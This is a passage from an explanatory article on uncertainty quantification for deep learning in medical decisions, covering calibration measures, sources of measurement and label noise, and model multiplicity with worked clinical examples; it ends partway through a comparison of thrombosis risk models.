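# Uncertainty quantification for deep learning in medical decisions: sources of uncertainty and obstacles to clinical use

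## What is uncertainty quantification, and why does medicine need it?

Uncertainty quantification measures how far a model's output may be wrong or may vary, and expresses the result as a probability, an interval, a set of possible answers or a score. For example, a statistical model might use a patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history to estimate a 65% risk of heart disease. This best estimate does not show whether training the model on a slightly different set of patients would have produced 63% or 40%. A doctor considering an invasive test would probably want to know how much the estimate could change.

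*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) shows how much the uncertainty of a predicted risk can differ between two patients. Kompa and colleagues drew 1,000 new datasets at random from a public heart-disease dataset, with some patients repeated and others left out (bootstrapping), and fitted a model to each. One patient had a predicted risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and the other had a risk of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, two standard deviations either way give a range of about 40% to 70% for the first patient and about 34% to 96% for the second. The second range is wide enough to support almost any clinical decision, and Kompa and colleagues would flag that patient as needing more information before a decision is made. (One sentence of the article swaps the two patients, but the standard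 deviations and the figure caption agree with the description here.)

Their models were logistic regressions, which have one weight for each clinical feature. Classical statistics has formulas for the spread of such simple models, but the formulas rest on assumptions that fail for a deep neural network, which may have millions of weights. The spread then has to be estimated another way. Clinicians do ask how uncertain a prediction is. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* describes a hospital team that used more than ten years of CT scans to build a risk model for thymic epithelial tumours, which are rare. The radiologists mainly wanted to know how sure they could be of the prediction for a new patient, given that the hospital could not enlarge the dataset.

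### How a network arrives at a probability

A deep network is a long chain of simple calculations in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. For a chest X-ray the first numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels. The last layer produces a single number z, the logit, which can take any value, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

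p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 50%, a logit of 2.2 becomes 90%, and a logit of −1.4 becomes 20%. With more than two possible diagnoses, a related function called softmax converts a list of logits into probabilities that add up to one.

To train a network, developers start with random weights and feed it cases whose answers they already know. A loss function scores each output, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true answer. If the patient has the disease, an output of 90% gives a loss of 0.105 and an output of 10% gives a loss of 2.303. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should lower the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

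With unlimited data, this loss would be lowest when the outputs equalled the true probabilities. But real training sets are finite, and the network goes over the same cases repeatedly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that once the network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, the loss can still fall if the outputs move closer to 0% and 100%, even if that confidence isn't justified for new patients. The sigmoid therefore keeps each output between 0 and 1 without ensuring that it behaves like a probability.

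### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more examples of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more or better data could reduce it.

The heart patients illustrate both. Even if the 65% were exactly right, the doctor would not know whether this patient is among the 65 in 100 who have heart disease, and data from a million more patients with the same measurements would not settle it. This uncertainty is aleatoric, although a different measurement, such as a scan, might well resolve it. The spread of 15.3 points is epistemic, because it arises from training models on different samples of patients, and a larger dataset would shrink it. It captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty, since all 1,000 models were logistic regressions and another type of model might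 give an estimate that differs from all of theirs.

*Decoding uncertainty for clinical decision-making* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Pederzanil and Laviola, 2025) lists where each kind of uncertainty arises in healthcare. Data-related sources include blood pressure that changes through the day and the finite precision of a weighing scale. Model-related sources include a model that omits the genetics of a disease, perhaps because nobody knows them, and a model that holds only for patients in a certain age range. *Application of uncertainty quantification to artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Seoni, Jahmunah and colleagues, 2023) draws the usual practical conclusion that better architecture, training and data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

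The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues class incomplete medical records as a source of aleatoric, or data-related, uncertainty, but a complete record would remove much of that uncertainty, which makes it epistemic by the definition above. Some researchers doubt that the two can be separated at all. The distinction is still useful in clinical practice because high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the model in particular. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a model that locates organs in MRI scans and is given a scan of a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. A well-built model should report high uncertainty, and the sensible response is deferral, in which the model gives no answer and the case passes to a clinician.

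### Calibration, and what an average can hide

Whether a model's probabilities deserve to be taken at face value is a question about groups of patients, because one patient either has the disease or does not. A model has good calibration if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration for a classifier as

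P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the network's confidence in its prediction. In words, among all the predictions that the network makes with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct.

Nobody can check this for every possible p with a finite number of patients. The usual course is to sort predictions into bins by stated probability, compare the average stated probability with the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the patients. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Suppose that a network gives 100 patients a 90% probability of disease and 70 of them have it, and that it gives another 300 patients a 20% probability and 60 of them have it. Then

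ECE = (100/400) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (300/400) × |0.20 − 0.20| = 0.05.

The small average error of 0.05 combines a group with no error and a group whose risk the network overstates by 20 points. If a treatment is worth its dangers only when the probability of disease exceeds 80%, all 100 patients in the overstated group will get it because the network predicts 90%, but none of them should because the true figure is 70%. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues recommend for high-risk uses, is the largest gap instead of the average, which is 0.20 here.

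Binning can also hide errors. Suppose a network gives 100 patients an 82% probability of disease and 92 of them have it, then gives another 100 patients an 88% probability and 78 of them have it. If both groups fall into one bin from 80% to 90%, the average stated probability and the observed frequency are both 85%, so the ECE is zero even though the network is off by 10 percentage points in each group. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for this reason, and reports a second measure alongside ECE.

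Calibration is also different from the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, which is usually measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for the 400 patients above is 0.71. Changing the stated 90% to 70% would make calibration perfect without changing the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a stated risk is right. Calibration would also be perfect if the model gave all 400 patients a risk of 32.5%, the group's overall rate of disease, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5 because the model would no longer distinguish between patients. So good calibration is no evidence that a model is useful. Studies of uncertainty often also use AUROC to test whether an uncertainty score ranks wrong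 predictions above correct ones, with the model's mistakes as the positive cases.

### Are deep networks overconfident?

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested much larger networks and found them poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet designed in 2016 was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Across most of their image and text datasets, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

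Calibration was worse in deeper or wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network during training. The researchers did not claim that these changes cause the problem, but one training run is suggestive. The error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images got worse, so the network was becoming better at picking the right category but worse at putting a probability on it.

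Their simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, T, which the developer chooses using held-out cases. It brought the ResNet's ECE down to 1.26% without changing any predicted category. In the example of the 400 patients, a T of about 2.6 turns the mistaken 90% into a correct 70%, but it also turns the correct 20% into 37%. A single T can therefore correct a network that is overconfident throughout, as the ResNet was, but not one whose probabilities are wrong for some patients and right for others.

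These results come from old networks, and none of the datasets was medical. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers, a newer design, tended to be better calibrated than convolutional networks such as ResNet on data like their training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) concludes from that work that a model's structure matters more than its size. The review also cites a proof by Bai and colleagues that even logistic regression, with few parameters and plenty of data, is inherently overconfident, so size cannot fully explain overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models are instead underconfident on data like their training data.

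That last result may not hold in the clinic. On the biomedical images in *Beyond Overconfidence*, the ranking of designs reversed, and convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested general-purpose vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on three sets of medical questions. Every model was overconfident, and larger ones were no better. *MVC-Bench* (2026) covers models that match images with text. On retinal photographs of diabetic patients, three of these models had ECEs between 4.4% and 6.7% before correction, within the range Guo and colleagues reported for ordinary photographs and text in 2017. It was fair to say then that modern networks are overconfident, but that summary is now too broad. The direction and size of the error depend on the model and the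 images, so a hospital needs to measure the calibration of the model it plans to use on patients like its own.

### Where the demand came from

People who certify computer simulations called for a formal discipline of uncertainty quantification. In nuclear stewardship, the work of keeping a weapons stockpile reliable, supercomputer simulations have replaced physical tests, so engineers have to establish how far to trust them. They do this in three steps, which Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues describe for healthcare models. Verification checks that the code solves the model's equations correctly. Validation checks that the results match measurements of the real system. Uncertainty quantification, in this older and narrower sense, studies how errors in the inputs carry through to the output.

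When a drug is infused at a constant rate, for example, its steady-state concentration in the blood equals the infusion rate divided by the rate at which the body clears the drug. At 100 milligrams an hour and a clearance of 5 litres an hour, the concentration is 20 milligrams per litre. If the patient's true clearance could be between 4 and 6 litres an hour, the concentration could be between 25 and about 17 milligrams per litre. The equation comes from pharmacology rather than from the data, so we know how an error in the clearance affects the calculated concentration, and we can check the result with a blood sample.

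A deep network has no such equation. Begoli, Brase and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Precision Medicine as an Accelerator for Next Generation Cognitive Supercomputing* that deep networks are poorly suited to analysis of how uncertainty propagates, and that there was "no current mathematical basis for UQ in ML". They came from US national laboratories and the Department of Energy, whose simulations had informed the response to the Fukushima accident and the Gulf oil spill. Their usual method was to run a simulation many times under different assumptions and starting conditions and use the spread of predictions to measure uncertainty. They thought uncertainty quantification had developed as an afterthought in their own field too, and might prove computationally intractable for the largest problems.

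The remark about machine learning is too strong if taken literally. The same paper describes networks that predict how tumours respond to drugs, and the team estimated the networks' uncertainty using dropout, a method with a published Bayesian justification. Ensembles and Bayesian networks were also available. But the team had no equivalent of the pharmacologist's equation, that is, no independent account of how the network should behave.

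A year later, Edmon Begoli of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tanmoy Bhattacharya of Los Alamos and Dimitri Kusnezov of the Department of Energy presented the argument to doctors and medical researchers in *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* (2019). They argued that medicine had been slow to adopt AI mainly because people hesitate to hand decisions to a machine when a patient's safety is at stake. They proposed a principled, formal discipline of uncertainty quantification like the one in stockpile stewardship. They thought the transfer would be difficult but possible, because medical AI learns from large datasets, often without a well-understood underlying theory.

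Medical statisticians had studied calibration for decades, as Kompa and colleagues acknowledge, but the habit had not carried over to the new machine-learning models. Kompa and colleagues looked at four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 and found that none had a way to abstain and none reported calibration. In an interview with Oak Ridge National Laboratory about the 2019 article, Begoli said that the subject was in its infancy in medical AI. Research has grown since then. Seoni and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2023 and included 107 studies that estimated uncertainty in deep learning for healthcare, most of them on medical images.

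Four main obstacles to clinical use remain, even though the number of studies has grown. No settled theory describes how a deep network should behave, so there is little to check an uncertainty estimate against. Most networks learn associations and contain no model of causes, so they can make confident but wrong predictions about what a treatment would do. Clinical data are noisy and incomplete, and they vary between hospitals, and the uncertainty estimates may fail on the same patients as the predictions. Many of the methods also need much more computation because they run or train a network many times.

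Begoli considered the absence of theory the hardest of these. In the interview, Begoli said that physicists knew the general structure of the atom before anyone could see one, whereas AI learns its decisions from data and no textbook explains how it should make them. Begoli wanted physicians, mathematicians and computer scientists to work on the problem together, with the Department of Energy and its laboratories in a leading role. That proposal is unsurprising from a director at one of those laboratories, but few other institutions had done this kind of work for so long.

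## How does noise in medical data make predictions uncertain?

Noise enters medical predictions at several points. The patient's body changes from minute to minute, instruments add measurement error, and imaging software reconstructs pictures from raw signals using settings that differ between hospitals. The labels used to train a model are also noisy measurements, often based on a clinician's visual judgment. Most of the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric.

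### Blood tests and blood pressure

A laboratory result varies for two reasons, according to *What’s in a number*. Biological variation is the fluctuation of a substance's level around a person's own set point, sometimes in a daily or seasonal rhythm. Analytical variation is the imprecision of the test, which appears even when the same instrument runs the same sample twice in quick succession. If the two are independent, their variances add. For example, if biological variation is 6% and analytical variation is 3%, the total variation is √(6² + 3²) = 6.7%, and a perfect instrument would only reduce it to 6%.

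Other errors affect many results at once. Li and Plebani (2026) point out in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that a result also depends on the reagent lot, calibration, instrument and sample condition. A model developed on one platform may do worse on another even when the test has the same name and unit.

A small error in a blood pressure reading can change whether a person is classified as hypertensive if the reading is near the threshold. *Within‐Visit Blood Pressure Variability and Protocol‐Dependent Hypertension Screening Classification* (Mamun, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,275 adults in Bangladesh, each with three readings from one visit, and compared the first reading with the average of the other two. The average systolic pressure differed by only 1.2 mmHg, but 22% of the people whose first reading was raised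 (140/90 or more) fell below the threshold on the later readings. This happened to 46% of those less than 5 mmHg over the threshold and 0.4% of those at least 20 mmHg over it. Part of this is regression towards the mean, since a group chosen for high readings includes many people whose error happened to be upward.

### Heart signals

Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions*, tested a commercial electrocardiography (ECG) machine with a built-in AI program. From ten seconds of normal heartbeat, the program estimates the chance that a patient already has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can come and go, and reports one of four risk levels. The researchers compared two recordings from each of 149 patients, made within four minutes of each other. The risk level changed in 51% of patients, usually by one level and in seven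 patients by two. Rerunning the program on stored recordings always gave the same results, so the changes came from differences between the recordings.

They also moved electrodes and added noise on purpose in 30 people. They concluded that shifting the chest electrodes influences the estimate, but the evidence is thin. Agreement with the first recording (weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.47 with the electrodes one rib space too high and 0.33 with them one space too low. But it was also 0.47 when the team repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes later, and 0.51 to 0.59 with the added noise. Thirty people are too few to separate the effect of the electrodes from the ordinary variation between recordings, which was already large.

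Noise also depends on the instrument. In *Validation of a Handheld 6-Lead Device for QT Interval Monitoring*, repeated measurements of the QT interval, a timing doctors use to check whether a drug is disturbing the heart, varied by ±22 milliseconds with a standard 12-lead machine and ±50 milliseconds with a handheld one.

Sampling rate limits the frequencies a recording can represent. The machine that Hamada and colleagues used takes 500 samples a second, so it can represent frequencies only up to 250 cycles a second. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025), a higher rate captures finer changes but gives the network more noise to fit, while a lower rate may miss short events.

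### Scans

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation passes through the body from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the image. The reconstruction kernel is a filter that sets the balance between sharpness and noise, so the same raw scan can yield a soft or a sharp image.

Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, ran a commercial program on 300 lung screening scans, each reconstructed in several ways. The program had to report whether each scan contained a nodule that would decide the patient's follow-up. Its sensitivity was 77.5% with a medium-soft reconstruction kernel and 31.5% with a sharp one. The program found most of the nodules on the sharp images (82%, compared with 87% on the medium-soft ones) but got their type wrong. When the radiologists' most important nodule was also the largest one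 the program found, the program and the radiologists agreed on its type in 88% of cases with the medium-soft kernel and 18% with the sharp one. In one published example, the program called a solid nodule calcified, and calcified nodules do not count towards follow-up.

*Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, 2026) used a different detector and compared 155 nodules that the detector found on both soft- and sharp-kernel versions of the same scans. The kernel changed the measured diameter by 0.27 mm on average, which moved 5.2% of the nodules across a size threshold used in follow-up guidelines. The detector's confidence did not change significantly. It reflected whether a nodule was present, not how uncertain its size was, so it was not a general measure of reliability. The scan's electronic label may not help either, because Soliman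 found identical kernel labels on images that had been reconstructed differently.

Lowering the radiation dose makes a CT image grainier. When Soliman simulated this noise, the nodule detector's confidence dropped, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but misses remained rare and the measured diameters stayed stable. The simulated noise did not match any particular scanner. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility* compares real standard-dose and low-dose scans from 94 patients, using 2,264 numerical features of lung nodules, such as texture. Average agreement between the two doses was high, but only 20% to 30% of the features agreed almost perfectly, depending on the reconstruction method.

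MRI scans are slow, and the patient may move during one and blur the image. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, and a trained network can then fill in the gaps. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, warn that such a network can produce plausible but wrong detail when a patient does not resemble its training images. They propose reconstructing the image several times from different subsets of the measurements and treating disagreement between the results as a warning. In a toy test, a network trained only on handwritten zeros gave less stable reconstructions of other digits, as they had hoped. They note that reconstructions of an ordinary but noisy image could also disagree.

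Some outputs are less sensitive to noise than others. *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* reports high repeatability for automatic measurements of the aorta, emphysema and bone on repeat scans, even with older equipment. In *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions*, three models estimated a person's age from brain scans taken half an hour apart, with a standard error of 0.8 to 1.4 years. Noise therefore has to be measured for each output, because a single figure for the scanner or the model would be of little use.

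### From a noisy reading to a noisy risk

An invented example shows how an error in the input carries through to the prediction. Suppose that the risk of a disease follows

logit(p) = −4 + 0.5x,

where p is the probability of disease, logit(p) is the number that the sigmoid function turns into p, and x is the true value of a blood test. The patient's reading is 6, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.

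| True value x | Logit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 6 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 7 | −0.5 | 38% |

If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 20%, the treatment threshold is x = 5.23, which is within the range of measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the patient, there is a 22% chance that the true value is below 5.23 and the patient should not be treated.

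The effect of a measurement error depends on the patient's predicted risk, p. The slope of the risk curve is 0.5 × p × (1 − p), which is about 10 percentage points per unit of x at a risk of 27%, but only 1 point per unit at a risk of 2%. The same small error in the blood test therefore changes the first patient's predicted risk about ten times as much as the second's. A deep network has no slope formula this short, and its output may be far from linear over the range of the error. For such cases, Li and Plebani suggest Monte Carlo simulation, which involves adding random errors of the right size to the inputs, running the model each time, and examining the spread of the predicted risks.

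Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. The average of four readings has an error of 0.5 instead of 1, and if that average is again 6, the range becomes 22% to 32%, which excludes the threshold. Running the same blood sample four times would not reduce the error as much, because all four readings would reflect the patient's biological state at a single moment.

Knowledge of other patients changes the answer too. Suppose that true values in this clinic average 4, with a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 6 is then more likely to be too high than too low, and the best estimate of the true value is

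4 + (2² / (2² + 1²)) × (6 − 4) = 5.6.

The risk at 5.6 is 23%, and the chance that the true value lies below the treatment threshold rises from 22% to 34%.

The factor of 0.8 in that formula also affects training. If developers fit a straight line to noisy readings instead of true values, the slope comes out too shallow by exactly this factor. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) cites this weakening as a reason why ignoring measurement error in the inputs can do serious harm. In the logistic example, the slope would fall from 0.5 to roughly 0.4. The shallower model is still right for new patients whose readings are equally noisy, because it was fitted to the risk associated with each reading. Adding the measurement error again would count it twice. The model's predictions become wrong in a hospital whose test is more or less precise than the one in the training data.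 Anyone who propagates noise through a model therefore needs to know whether it was trained on true values or on readings. Most medical networks are trained on readings.

When a result depends on several processing steps, the uncertainty from each step has to be carried through to the result. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) describes a scanning procedure that generates many plausible images from the measurements collected so far, outlines the heart in each, and uses the outlines to calculate a range of values for the ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat). The scan stops once the spread of these values, corrected using a method based on conformal prediction, is small enough. The spread reflects only the uncertainty in reconstructing the images, because the network that draws the outlines gives one fixed answer per image. If that network consistently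 misplaces the heart wall, the spread will not reveal the error.

### Errors that all point the same way

The blood-test example depends on errors being as likely to be high as low. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, don't meet that condition. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five fingertip models with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. On average, the readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

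The home-monitoring scheme that supplied these oximeters told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. When a blood sample showed a true oxygen saturation of 92% or less, the oximeters still read above 94% in many cases. Depending on the device, this happened in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin.

Repeating a measurement does not remove a systematic error. If the blood test in the example reads 1 unit too high for some group of patients, a patient in that group with a reading of 6 has a true value of 5 and a risk of 18%. A hundred readings would still average 6 and give a risk of 27% with almost no apparent uncertainty. The error can be found only by comparing the instrument with a more accurate method, as Martin and colleagues did with the blood samples. Reconstruction kernels and differences between scanners also produce systematic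 errors. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis*, the agreement between one model's estimates was above 0.98 for repeat scans on the same machine and as low as 0.61 for scans on different machines.

### Labels are measurements too

The correct answers in a training set are often one expert's opinion, and experts differ. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital independently rated the same 60 cases from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care dataset. The average agreement between pairs of models,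 measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A model trained on one person's ratings reproduces that person's rating habits. One consultant rated six of the 60 training cases E and two C, while another rated one E and 22 C. The first consultant's model put 11% of the new records in category E, and the second's put 1.5% there. Neither model's output could show that another consultant would have disagreed. The models were mainly random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than deep networks. With only 60 training cases, some of the disagreement between the models must also come from the small sample.

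The usual remedy is a majority vote, but it worked poorly in Glasgow. A model trained on the majority label of all eleven consultants had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.25 on the new records. The score rose to 0.44 when the vote included only consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well. Voting can work better elsewhere. In *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach*, a network trained on labels that gastroenterologists agreed on scored 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for the best network trained on one person's labels, and it needed fewer images.

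A majority vote discards the size of the majority, even when it picks the best category. If seven of ten dermatologists call a mole benign, the training label is "benign", and training pushes the network's predicted probability of "benign" towards 100%. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show the effect on artificial data in which one group of cases has a 70/30 split. They used majority labels to apply temperature scaling, the one-number correction for overconfidence. The expected calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against those labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn at random from the 70/30 split. The standard check uses majority labels, so a developer would have seen only the improvement.

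Their remedy is to fit the correction to the full spread of opinions. One label per case is enough if it comes from a randomly chosen reader rather than the majority vote, because across many such cases 30% of the labels will then be the minority one. Their best method cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. However, the disagreement in the two medical datasets in these tests was simulated, so we don't yet know how well the method works with real clinicians.

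*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their labels is itself the truth. This is reasonable for a category that exists only as a judgement, such as tumour grade, but less convincing for a mole, which either is or isn't a melanoma. If three in ten dermatologists suspect cancer, the probability of cancer need not be 30%, and a biopsy would give a better label than any number of opinions.

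However, pathologists also disagree. In *A comprehensive multi-domain dataset for mitotic figure detection*, two experts disagreed on 20% of the cells that might have been dividing. A third expert settled those cases and split them 52% to 48%, so their majority labels were almost as likely to go one way as the other. Agreement also depends on how detailed the labels are. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, five pathologists had an average pairwise agreement of 0.74 out of 1 on where the tumour cells were, but only 0.42 when they also had to name the type of cell.

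### Networks that learn their own noise level

In the blood-test example the size of the error was known. When it isn't, a network can estimate it from the data. The developer gives the network two outputs for each patient, a prediction f and a noise level s, and trains it to minimise

(y − f)²/(2s²) + ½ log s²,

where y is the observed value. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that a bell curve with centre f and standard deviation s assigns to y.

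The first term is the squared error divided by twice the variance. A larger s shrinks this term for any given error, so minimizing it alone would make s grow without limit. The second term prevents this because it increases with s. Suppose the network's predictions for a certain kind of patient are typically off by 10 mmHg. With s = 10, the loss is 0.5 + 2.30 = 2.80. It rises to 2 + 1.61 = 3.61 if s is too small, at 5, and to 0.125 + 3.00 = 3.12 if s is too large, at 20. The loss is lowest when s matches the typical error, so the network learns which patients are hard to predict without anyone labelling them as noisy.

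The formula also shows how the estimated noise level, s, can be wrong. If a large network memorises its training cases, its errors on them shrink towards zero and s shrinks too, although data from new patients are as noisy as ever. The estimate can also be too high. During training, each case shifts the prediction in proportion to (f − y)/s², so once the network has assigned a high s to a difficult group, further training does little to improve its predictions for that group, and what looks like noise may be a pattern the network failed to learn. Finally, s cannot capture systematic error. If every y in the training data comes from an oximeter that reads 1.5 points too high, f learns the inflated value, the differences between y and f stay small, and the network estimates low noise.

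Recent MRI results are encouraging within these limits. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) uses a related method, quantile regression, which learns upper and lower bounds for each pixel without assuming a bell curve. On brain images made from a quarter of the usual measurements, the predicted uncertainty had a correlation of 0.91 with the true error, and a rank correlation of 0.75. The predicted uncertainty also rose, as it should, when the scan used a different sampling pattern from the training data. A high correlation shows that predicted uncertainty tends to be higher where the error is larger, but the bounds could still be too narrow or too wide everywhere.

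### Test-time augmentation

Another approach, test-time augmentation, alters the image rather than the network. The software makes several copies of a patient's scan, each changed in some way, such as being slightly rotated, brightened or given added noise, and runs the network on each. If the output is an outline, the software reverses any rotation before comparing the results. If the results vary widely, the prediction depends on details that could easily have been different in a scan taken on another day.

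How informative the spread is depends on the alterations. Rotating a CT image does not show how its reconstruction kernel affects the prediction, and imitating a different kernel is difficult. Soliman's simulated kernel change shifted nodule diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real change did, but altered the image's fine texture only about one-eighth as much. A network that saw the same alterations during training may also have learned to ignore them, in which case its predictions for the copies will agree whether they are right or wrong. Some alterations change the correct answer, for example when enlarging an image pushes a nodule over a size threshold. The spread also does not reveal systematic errors that all the copies share, such as those caused by a sharp kernel.

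The best check is against real repeat scans. *The impact of uncertainty estimation on radiomic segmentation reproducibility and scan–rescan repeatability* tested networks that outline kidneys in MRI, counting how many image features came out nearly the same on a second scan. Compared with the network's ordinary outlines, test-time augmentation raised the share of repeatable texture features from 38% to 49% but lowered the share of repeatable simple brightness features from 67% to 61%. Monte Carlo dropout, which disturbs the network instead of the image, did better on both, with 54% for texture and 72% for brightness. An outline that is wrong in the same place on both scans would also count as repeatable, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

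When a second measurement is quick to take, taking it may be better than simulating it. An ECG lasts ten seconds, and Hamada and colleagues needed only a second recording to show that half of the risk levels were unstable.

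## How do network design and training choices make predictions uncertain?

Equally accurate models can give the same patient different predictions, a problem called predictive multiplicity. A patient's predicted risk would therefore depend on which model the developers ended up with, even if every measurement were perfect. This uncertainty is epistemic and comes from the type of model, its size, the random numbers used in training, the training settings and the particular patients in the dataset.

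### Why one dataset fits many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they argue that underspecification is a main reason why models fail in real use.

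The simplest example from D'Amour's team is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not β and D separately. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 5% with the second. When the team fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the initial guess for D.

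Deep networks often have more weights than training cases, so many combinations of weights fit the data about equally well. Training stops at one of these combinations, and which one depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the training cases. If networks trained from different starting weights all score about the same on similar patients, the scores can't show which network is right.

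An underspecified training procedure can produce a good network or a bad one from the same data, whereas some flaws in the data mislead every network. In one set of skin photographs, for example, doctors had drawn ink around lesions they thought were cancerous, so any network trained to be accurate on those photographs would learn to use the ink.

### One patient, five predictions

Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five types of model on 6,087 patients with leg symptoms. Ultrasound showed that 1,146 of them (19%) had deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. All five models used the same six inputs: age, sex, D-dimer blood test result, previous thrombosis, active cancer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. Because a missed clot can be fatal, the team flagged every patient with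 a predicted risk above 2%.

The table shows the predictions for patient 195 and each model's results at the 2% threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a clot whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it doesn't flag.

| Model | AUROC | Patient 195's risk | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 1.1% | 98% | 31% |
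| Neural network | 0.84 | 1.2% | 82% | 75% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 2.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0% | 81% | 81% |

The two most extreme predictions, 0% and 10%, come from models with clearly poor calibration. The random forest's "probability" is the share of its 1,000 decision trees that vote for a clot, so a clot is still possible when the model predicts 0%. A support vector machine produces scores that a second model has to convert into probabilities.

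Ridge regression is logistic regression with a penalty that pulls predictions towards the average risk, which was 19% here. Its calibration looked nearly right overall, but it flagged all 6,087 patients. Its predicted risk of 2.8% for patient 195 is therefore of little use for judging this patient's own risk.

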